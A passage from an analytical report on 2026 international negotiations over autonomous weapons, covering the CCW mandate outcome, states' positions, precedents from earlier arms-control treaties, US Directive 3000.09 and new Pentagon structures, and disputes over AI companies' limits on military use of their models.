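The final wording does not specify what kind of document the experts in Geneva are to write, and that omission matters more than the choice of verb. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, so the committee knew from the start that it was drafting a treaty. States adopted that convention in 2024. In Geneva, any government can spend the next two years disputing what kind of document the experts are writing. The American delegate had spoken in September of "the elaboration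 of an instrument", so the United States could presumably accept the final wording easily.

Accounts differ on who was to blame. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the result to Russia and the United States in its headline, as Løvold does. The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report, says Russia's opposition weakened the outcome, although it lists the United States and Israel among the opponents of binding rules. Løvold names only Russia as objecting in the last hours. The evidence suggests that Russia and the United States both pushed the text towards guidelines and that Russia alone stopped the final attempt to keep the word "negotiate". Nobody can know whether the United States would have stopped it if Russia had not.

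### The reasons states gave

Russia told the September meeting that humanitarian law already applies fully to autonomous weapons and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It added that the weapons have large advantages, which could reduce the harm they do. It called human control important but said each state should decide what form it takes. A government could meet that standard with almost any arrangement. Two months before the meeting, Russian forces had probably let software choose a target in Zaporizhzhia.

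The United States likewise thinks existing law is an adequate framework, and diplomats told Le Poidevin that its position had hardened over the previous six months. In public it mostly argued that the work was unfinished. Its delegate said it was still an open question how the existing rules apply to particular uses of these weapons, and when a state must review a weapon again after modifying it. The second question is a practical problem because a drone maker may update its software every few weeks. Austria had already told the September meeting that more deliberation would not settle what the group had failed to settle in its final week, and New Zealand later said that negotiators could deal with the disputed points. The American questions are better reasons for adding technical sessions to a negotiation than for postponing one.

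Turkey was the most direct, saying that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. It also wanted nothing in the text to limit legitimate research and industry, or to oblige states to share source code or training data. India asked for more time to deliberate because the technology is changing quickly, and warned against stigmatising it. It also said that states "inhabit different security realities", presumably a reference to neighbours such as China and Pakistan.

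Singapore made the most persuasive case for waiting. Its delegate said that many countries would see a binding instrument as the gold standard, but that a premature one would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building these weapons stayed out. South Korea and Japan also stressed the need to include the major powers. This is an objection only to the timing of a treaty, not to its aim. But the most capable states can stay out for as long as they like, so waiting for them lets them decide when, or whether, negotiations begin.

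France and Germany had signed the 2025 working paper in favour of negotiating. In November, France called for a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany for an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. Switzerland said in September that it wanted a binding instrument but was open to a mixed text. A mixed text would let states put a few bans in the binding part and advice on testing and training in the other, where experts could update it without parliaments having to ratify a new treaty. But opponents of binding rules could agree to the structure and then insist that every disputed rule belongs in the non-binding part.

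Press reports agree that Russia, the United States and Israel opposed binding rules. They are less consistent about other countries, partly because anonymous diplomats described some of the positions. The table compares what eight governments said on the record in September with how the press described their positions.

| Country | On the record in September | In press reports |
|---|---|---|
| China | Wanted a "mutually acceptable" mandate, reached by consensus | Not named among the opponents |
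| India | Wanted more time to deliberate and no parallel set of rules | Backed the US preference for guidelines |
| Turkey | Opposed any step towards a binding instrument | Resisted binding rules |
| United Kingdom | Wanted a mandate with "broad support" | Resisted binding rules |
| Japan | Wanted rules "that can command consensus" | Resisted binding rules |
| South Korea | Wanted talks to continue with all major states | Resisted binding rules |
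| France | Could accept a mandate to negotiate | Wanted a "hybrid document" |
| Germany | Wanted further work on a "meaningful instrument" | Wanted an instrument but not a binding protocol |

Only Turkey's public statement fully matches the label "resisted binding rules". In September, Britain, Japan and South Korea asked for consensus rather than rejecting a treaty, though requiring consensus has much the same effect while Russia and the United States are opposed. China's position is the hardest to determine because its delegate supported the "continuous development of rules" without saying whether they should be binding. China has no need to state its position if it expects other governments to block a treaty.

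### A "significant achievement" or two lost years

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass could be seen as half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, said the outcome showed that diplomacy could still deliver results in a deeply divided world. A diplomat from a country that wanted a treaty told Reuters that it was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

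Beatrice Fihn, founder of Lex International, said the parties were "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots said the delay puts civilians at risk. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, called the result a "damp squib" that raised doubts about whether the CCW was a workable place to negotiate.

The two sides were comparing the decision with different documents. It is a small advance on the 2023 mandate, because the experts must now write an instrument and not just a set of elements for one. But it is a large retreat from Peru's draft, since within about thirty-six hours the parties gave up the protocol, the negotiation and any mention of prohibitions, and kept only the date.

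Nakamitsu's description fits the September text better than the November decision. After a decade of disagreement, Russia, the United States, China and the countries most in favour of a ban had accepted the same description of the weapons and some requirement of human judgement. The expert group's mandate was ending in November, so they could have lost the group. According to a Brazilian diplomat, countries that wanted rules softened their positions at the end because they feared leaving with nothing.

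### What the talks show about time

States have effectively missed the deadline that Guterres and Spoljaric set in 2023. In den Bosch said in March that they would realistically miss it, Le Poidevin reported. The experts do not report until 2028, and the parties must then agree by consensus to adopt the result as a protocol. A CCW protocol enters into force six months after twenty states have consented to it. Even if the parties adopted one in late 2028 and twenty governments joined at once, it would not take effect until 2029, and it would bind only the states that had joined.

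The talks failed in November because a few governments did not want to be bound, not because the group lacked time. It had met formally for thirty days over three years, and delegates had a text that more than 70 states were ready to use. If the opposing governments hold the same views in 2028, another two years of meetings, or even ten, will produce the same result.

There is some evidence that those views are hardening, which would be a reason to worry about delay. The American position hardened within six months, according to Le Poidevin's diplomatic source, and the September text lost provisions that were in earlier drafts. Guterres, the most prominent advocate of a treaty, leaves office at the end of 2026. But the number of countries ready to negotiate rose by more than half between September 2025 and March 2026, and the vote in the General Assembly's committee rose slightly. Support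 has therefore grown among states that were free to join a treaty anyway, while the states whose consent the CCW needs have moved away from one or stayed where they were.

This record gives the ICRC's warning only limited support. The talks have moved more slowly than the development of the weapons. The first expert meeting took place years before either side in Ukraine was testing drones that search for targets. But the record does not show that opposition hardened because the weapons were spreading. A change of policy in Washington could explain the American shift just as well, and a later administration could reverse that policy.

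### Ways around the veto

Under Article 8 of the CCW, the parties can trigger a conference on a new protocol without first reaching consensus. Any party can propose the protocol in writing to the UN Secretary-General, who asks all the others for their views. If a majority agrees, at least 65 of the 128 parties, the Secretary-General calls a conference open to every state. Panama suggested in September that the parties explore this option, which also appeared in a paper by Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore.

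According to Stop Killer Robots, 66 parties had said by August that they were ready to negotiate from the draft, one more than Article 8 requires. Some of them might not support a conference that the major powers opposed. The convention also requires states to adopt a new protocol in the same manner as the convention itself, which delegates adopted in 1980 without a vote. Russia could argue that this means consensus, and a conference that a majority had called might then fail for the same reason as the one in November.

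Every UN member has one vote in the General Assembly, and none has a veto. A majority could pass a resolution that starts negotiations and sets rules for adopting the text by vote. More than 60 UN members that have not joined the CCW could take part fully. The Assembly has already held consultations on autonomous weapons in New York. The 163 votes of October 2026 suggest that a majority is possible, but a government that votes to encourage the Geneva talks may not vote to replace them. South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, warned in September against moving the subject out of the CCW.

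A group of willing states could also negotiate its own treaty at a conference hosted by one of them, as states have done with weapons treaties before. In den Bosch warned in March that some countries might attempt such a "breakaway treaty", and Løvold wrote after the November conference that states serious about rules would have to look elsewhere. A separate treaty would probably be the fastest route, since the organisers could choose the procedure and invite only governments that accept the aim.

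A treaty made outside the CCW would have a stronger text, because the states drafting it would not need to satisfy Russia. They could restore the requirements on predictability and add the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people. In the Geneva talks of September 2025, Austria warned that adopting a poor definition just to achieve consensus could damage the subject for decades, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The United States answered that the group could have both quality and consensus. The cuts of September 2026 suggest that Austria's worry was justified, at least for the provisions on predictability.

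The drawback is that the treaty would not bind the countries that matter most. The weapons in the reports from Libya and Ukraine came from makers in Turkey, Israel, Russia and Ukraine, and the first three countries oppose binding rules. Members would have to keep control of their own weapons, but the treaty could do little to stop others from acquiring such weapons. It might shrink the market by stopping members from buying them, but even that has limits, since the Kargu-2 and the Harpy reached Libya despite a UN arms embargo. India and South Korea fear that a second forum would also produce competing rules, so that two armies fighting side by side might define the same weapon differently.

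Supporters of a treaty have some leverage, because Russia, the United States, India and South Korea all want to keep the subject in the CCW. Russia said in September that discussing it anywhere else would be counterproductive. A credible threat to take the issue elsewhere would therefore put pressure on these states. The threat was not credible in November, when treaty supporters were visibly afraid of leaving with no result. They could make it more credible by preparing a General Assembly resolution or a separate conference during 2027, and going ahead if the experts' report in 2028 contains no binding rules.

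## Earlier weapons treaties and today's national rules

The ICRC says the risks of autonomous weapons will be "far harder to contain" once armies have widely deployed them. Its main precedent is the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, which governments adopted before the weapon was in wide use. But the ICRC also lists the treaties on chemical weapons, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions as successes. Governments agreed on all three after armies had used the weapons for decades, so late treaties are possible. They differ from the laser ban, and from one another, mainly in who joined and what happened to the weapon afterwards.

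### Four bans, one early and three late

Government experts began preparing the CCW's first review conference in early 1994, and the parties adopted the laser protocol there in October 1995. It forbids the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently. It does not forbid making them, and it does not cover the lasers that armies use to measure distances, guide bombs or disable enemy sensors, even if these sometimes blind someone by accident. About 110 states have joined, including the United States, Russia and China, and there is no good evidence that any army has used blinding lasers widely since. The ban came early, though a Chinese manufacturer was already advertising a portable blinding laser in 1995 and the US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser, which it dropped the month the parties adopted the protocol.

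Anti-personnel mines had been a standard weapon since the Second World War. In May 1996 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed by consensus on limits on mines that many governments thought too weak. That October, Canada invited governments to return to Ottawa and sign a complete ban by the end of 1997. They negotiated outside the CCW, under rules that allowed a vote, and agreed on a text in eleven months. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined.

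The mine treaty still changed a great deal. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and the United States, though outside the treaty, used almost none for three decades after the 1991 Gulf War. Campaigners' annual count of people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013, but was above 6,000 again by 2024. The count depends heavily on which wars are going on and includes improvised mines laid by armed groups, so the treaty was only partly responsible for the fall and had little to do with the rise.

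Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area, and many of these fail to explode on landing but can explode later when somebody picks them up. In November 2006 the CCW's parties could not agree to negotiate a ban. Norway gathered states willing to negotiate one in February 2007, and they adopted a treaty in Dublin fifteen months later. It has about 110 members, which have destroyed nearly 1.5 million of the weapons. Russia, Ukraine and the United States are not members. Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions in their war, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023.

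Chemical weapons fit the ICRC's argument least well. Armies used gas on a vast scale in the First World War, and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus as the CCW does, gave its negotiators a full mandate in 1984 and agreed on a text in 1992. The treaty bans possession as well as use, and an inspectorate in The Hague checks compliance. It has 193 members, including the United States and Russia, which held most of the world's stocks. In July 2023 inspectors confirmed that the last of about 72,000 tonnes of declared stocks had been destroyed. Inspections did not stop Syria from using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013, but no other ban on a widely used weapon has achieved as much.

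| Weapon | When governments banned it | From start of talks to text | Members | Main states outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Before wide use | About 20 months | About 110 | None of the largest military powers |
| Anti-personnel mines | After wide use | 11 months | About 160 | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan |
| Cluster munitions | After wide use | 15 months | About 110 | United States, Russia, China, India, Israel |
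| Chemical weapons | After wide use | About 8 years | 193 | Egypt, Israel, North Korea |

### States that have left

The mine treaty lost five members in the winter of 2025–26. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December, Finland in January and Poland in February. All five border Russia and cited the threat from it as their reason. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension, and a state that gives notice of withdrawal during a war remains bound until the war ends. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, the first country to do so.

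These departures suggest that a treaty on autonomous weapons might not hold under pressure. The five states accepted the mine ban when an invasion seemed unlikely and withdrew when it seemed possible. They might also abandon a rule that made their drones depend on a radio link the enemy could jam. But more than nine in ten members stayed, and the states that left had to give six months' notice and defend the decision in public. A treaty that allows withdrawal may also attract governments that would refuse a permanent commitment.

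### Whether armies wanted the weapon

Whether a ban came early or late does not explain the differences in the table very well. Nearly all the major powers joined the early ban and one of the late ones. The two fastest negotiations were both for late bans, and they were fast because the organisers left out governments that would have slowed them down.

A weapon's military value better explains whether states gave it up. Smoke, dust and goggles all weaken a blinding laser, and a soldier can usually do more with a rifle. By the end of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union had masks, protective suits and nuclear weapons, so gas added little to their power and was a problem to store. Both could give up blinding lasers and gas with little military loss. Russia and the United States still expected to need mines and cluster munitions to stop advancing troops, so they stayed out of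 the treaties banning them.

An older ban, on aerial bombing, made almost no difference even though it came before the first powered aeroplane had flown. In 1899, governments at The Hague agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature". When they tried to renew it in 1907, aircraft had begun to look useful, and Germany, France and Russia did not sign. Italian pilots were bombing targets in Libya by 1911.

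Armies want autonomous weapons, mostly to get round jamming, so these weapons look more like aircraft in 1907 than like blinding lasers. But the ICRC is asking governments to give up only some uses of the technology, much as the laser protocol banned one use of lasers and protected the rest. Armies might give up weapons that target people if they could keep those that target tanks or missiles. However, the reported test near Bakhmut suggests some demand for drones that target soldiers, and this demand could grow.

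Four treaties and a failed declaration are a small sample, and the ICRC naturally picks precedents that worked, but these cases still give its forecast some support. In 1995 no army had built its plans around blinding lasers, so no general had much to lose from a ban. Waiting will probably lead to a treaty without the states that use the weapon most, though it does not make a treaty impossible and has not made negotiations slower.

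### Weapons that differ only in their software

Chemical weapons inspectors can weigh a tank of nerve agent, take a sample and watch it being burned. Countries in the mine treaty report how many mines they hold and destroy them by a deadline. Neither method would work for autonomous weapons, because a supervised drone and an autonomous one may have the same body, camera, computer and warhead.

Suppose an army shows inspectors 10,000 drones whose software waits for an operator to choose each target. The day after the inspectors check the code and leave, the army starts loading a version that chooses targets itself. The new version costs nothing to copy and takes minutes to install on each drone, and satellites can't detect the change. Even if the inspectors correctly counted zero autonomous weapons on Monday, the army could have 10,000 by the end of the week.

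There is already a very large supply of drones that could be made autonomous. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine. Most unmanned systems still depend on a continuous link to an operator, so software that removes this dependence could make much of an existing arsenal autonomous without any new aircraft. "Before the weapons are widespread" therefore does not describe a clear moment, because the drones are already widespread and the software could follow quickly.

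Governments could partly verify compliance with a treaty. It might require each drone to keep a protected record of which software it ran and what its operator ordered, so that an army accused of an unlawful strike could prove it had complied. But an attack drone usually destroys its own memory, and an army will not willingly show an enemy its target profile, because the enemy could build decoys to match it. Inspectors could also look for physical signs, such as a missing antenna. A drone without one, like those Ukraine recovered in Zaporizhzhia, cannot take orders by radio after launch. If a treaty required every armed drone to carry a working link, inspectors could check for one even on a wreck, but the rule would also cover missiles that only fly to fixed coordinates.

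A treaty can do without inspections, as the laser protocol does. But the mine and cluster treaties rely heavily on public condemnation for enforcement, and people can only condemn a violation they can identify. Anti-personnel mines are easy to recognise, as are the eye injuries that banned lasers would cause. When an autonomous drone kills someone, however, its wreck often looks the same as a piloted drone's.

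Software makes a late agreement easier in one respect. The United States needed decades and tens of billions of dollars to destroy its chemical weapons, whereas an army that gave up autonomous targeting could keep its drones and change the program. The ICRC's argument that delay raises the cost of a ban is therefore weaker for autonomous weapons than for most others. The army would still lose the ability to strike through jamming, which may matter a great deal to it, and it could easily restore autonomous targeting later.

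### What the Pentagon's directive requires

Without a treaty, the only restraints are existing law, legal reviews of new weapons and any rules governments set for themselves. The United States has the most detailed public rules. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, replaced a 2012 version. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

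The directive never defines "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping this ambiguity from the earlier version. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained that the 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop", and the 2023 version added neither rule. An officer can exercise judgement by deciding where and when to launch a weapon that then picks its own targets, although many people think the directive requires a person to approve each attack.

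Other parts of the Department of Defense directive are more exact. Testers must try each system in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and if it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator before continuing. Trained operators need clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. These requirements resemble the ICRC's limits, but the Department lets commanders choose the limits themselves. A commander who intends a drone to search a town for two days could comply with the directive, while the ICRC's rules would forbid the mission because civilians live there.

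The directive requires approval from three senior officials before most autonomous weapons enter formal development, and from three again before troops receive them. It exempts weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles under an operator's supervision, but only if they fire at equipment such as missiles and drones. The directive does not ban weapons meant to kill people autonomously, but they would need both approvals.

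As written, the directive addresses the software problem by requiring the full review when an existing weapon is made autonomous, or when the algorithms or intended targets of a weapon that has already passed change substantially. But a weapon avoids the review if none of its modes is "intended" to work autonomously. The description that states accepted in Geneva in September 2026 depends instead on what a system can do, so a drone with an unused autonomous mode might be classified differently under the two texts. Like that description, the directive exempts weapons that attack only a "specific target group" picked by an operator.

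The Pentagon enforces the directive on itself, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson refused to comment on the review of any particular weapon, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how often officials have rejected one. The reviews may be as rigorous as CSIS believes, but other governments cannot confirm this, which limits how much the directive can reassure a rival.

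### The rewrite that Trump ordered

On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a yearly review of it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, but also to make sure their systems are reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, which is close to the ICRC's idea of human control. The memorandum does not say whether the new directive should keep the senior reviews or the phrase about human judgement.

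The deadline fell on 3 September, the day before states adopted the expert group's report in Geneva. No revised text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 directive is the best available, though uncertain, guide to American policy.

Some members of Congress want to stop the Pentagon from changing the rules on its own. Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy combat pilot, added a provision to the Senate's annual defence bill that would write the directive into law, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The bill would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress, and would let it use AI to plan attacks only with "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The bill does not define those levels either. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous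 Weapons Rules* described its path through Congress as uncertain, partly because the House version was less extensive.

A separate bill from two Democrats and a Republican in the House would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon, with an exemption for missile defence. The "or" means that oversight alone would be enough, and oversight can mean watching a weapon that needs nobody's approval. For five years, commanders would also have to verify AI-generated targets against a source that did not use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This check is sensible, but it might not have saved the school in Minab, because the outdated database was a source that did not use AI.

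A statute would bind later defence secretaries and give Congress a right to information, which a directive cannot do. It would still leave the United States free to build autonomous weapons.

### A command and a budget for drones

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to speed the adoption of drones and robots across the US armed forces (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Some reports, including Stanciuc's, date the command to October. It is not yet fully established. A Pentagon memo of 30 November sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating its commander and 1 October 2027 for starting operations (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The new command needs legislation, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate the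 powers already available if Congress does not act.

The name is broader than the ICRC's term. The command will cover unmanned systems in general, including drones that people pilot, so its creation does not mean that the United States has decided to let machines choose targets. Its mission statement, as Vincent quotes it, is about building cheap unmanned weapons quickly and "winning the cost exchange", meaning that the fighting should cost the enemy more than it costs the United States. The quoted part does not mention human judgement, which the directive would still require.

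For the 2027 financial year, the Pentagon asked Congress for about $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had previously received about $226 million, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon’s New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026). The request is about 240 times the earlier amount. Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Pentagon whether the group had anyone assigned to reducing civilian harm while it develops and tests weapons (Gallego, 2026), a reasonable question given the cuts to such staff elsewhere.

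This is the best current evidence for the ICRC's forecast. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will set up its own part of the new command, and the Pentagon is creating new career paths for robotics. By 2028, when the experts in Geneva are due to report, the United States could have a four-star general, thousands of specialists and many suppliers with a stake in these weapons. They would not necessarily oppose a ban on targeting people, but they would probably oppose a limit on how long a drone may search or a rule that it must keep a radio link.

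Countries also respond to their competitors' choices. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that American leaders have said the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Rivals can cite the new command to make the same argument.

### Britain and China

Britain's policy, published in 2022, opposes weapons that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". Involvement throughout a weapon's life includes designing, testing and launching it, so a British commander could arguably satisfy the policy without approving individual strikes, even though it sounds stricter than the American wording. Ministers can also change the policy without a vote in Parliament. The Cove, an Australian Army publication, treats the American, British and NATO wordings as separate formulas, so allies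 in one operation may follow different standards.

China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. Among other things, the weapon must be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately and be able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. No sensible army would want such a weapon. A drone that hunts tanks by itself but can be switched off would fall outside the definition, so China could support its ban and go on developing almost everything the ICRC wants to restrict. China publishes nothing comparable to Directive 3000.09 on how it approves weapons, so outsiders are even less able to check its practice than the Pentagon's.

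### What Trump and Xi said about human control

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) that no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

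The three accounts are compatible but do not describe the same commitment. China's wording covers AI in general and does not mention targets. Bessent's covers military decisions, but being "involved" is a low standard. An Israeli officer who approves a name in twenty seconds would meet it, as would a commander who launches a drone to hunt for tanks. Neither account commits either country to having a person choose each target.

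In November 2024 Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that in writing. That promise was easier to write down, perhaps because it was narrower and neither government wanted to hand the decision to software. If Bessent's account is right, the 2026 understanding covers far more weapons but is much less precise. Neither side can enforce it, and without a text neither could show that the other had broken it. Its value is mainly that China and the United States have both publicly accepted the principle of human control, which negotiators can quote back to them.

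### Limits set by AI companies

AI companies can refuse to sell their models for certain uses. Anthropic supplied Claude to the US military but would not allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Its stated reason on weapons was that present models are not reliable enough. This differs from the ICRC's moral objection and could disappear as models improve. The Pentagon wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use". Accepting that term would have removed Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons, because neither the law nor Directive 3000.09 forbids them as such.

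The dispute escalated in February and March 2026, when the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger military systems. Anthropic sued, and the first court rulings that spring conflicted. In June, The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* still described the dispute as ongoing.

Trump's memorandum of that month then made the government's position a general policy. Agencies must make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade, prevent the use of or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although the White House allows exceptions of up to a year. The government has a serious argument that, just as armies do not let shell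 manufacturers choose their targets, they should not let a supplier switch off software in the middle of a war, because that would give it power over soldiers' lives that nobody elected it to have.

Under the memorandum, a company can still turn down a contract, but once the military depends on its model, the company may have no practical way to object to a new use. Limits in a contract also depend on their wording. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon as the dispute with Anthropic broke out. The term it published bars the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The directive requires "appropriate" judgement rather than human control over each strike, so this limit may add little to the Pentagon's own rules, which the Pentagon can change.

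Even a firm refusal would address only part of the problem. It matters most for systems like Maven, but another company can usually take over that work. Developers of cheap drones can use free software to train a program to recognise vehicles, without asking any of the leading AI companies. Anthropic could close the accounts of the Russian developers who were building a drone swarm with Claude, but it could not take back the code they had already written or stop them from continuing with a model that anyone can download.
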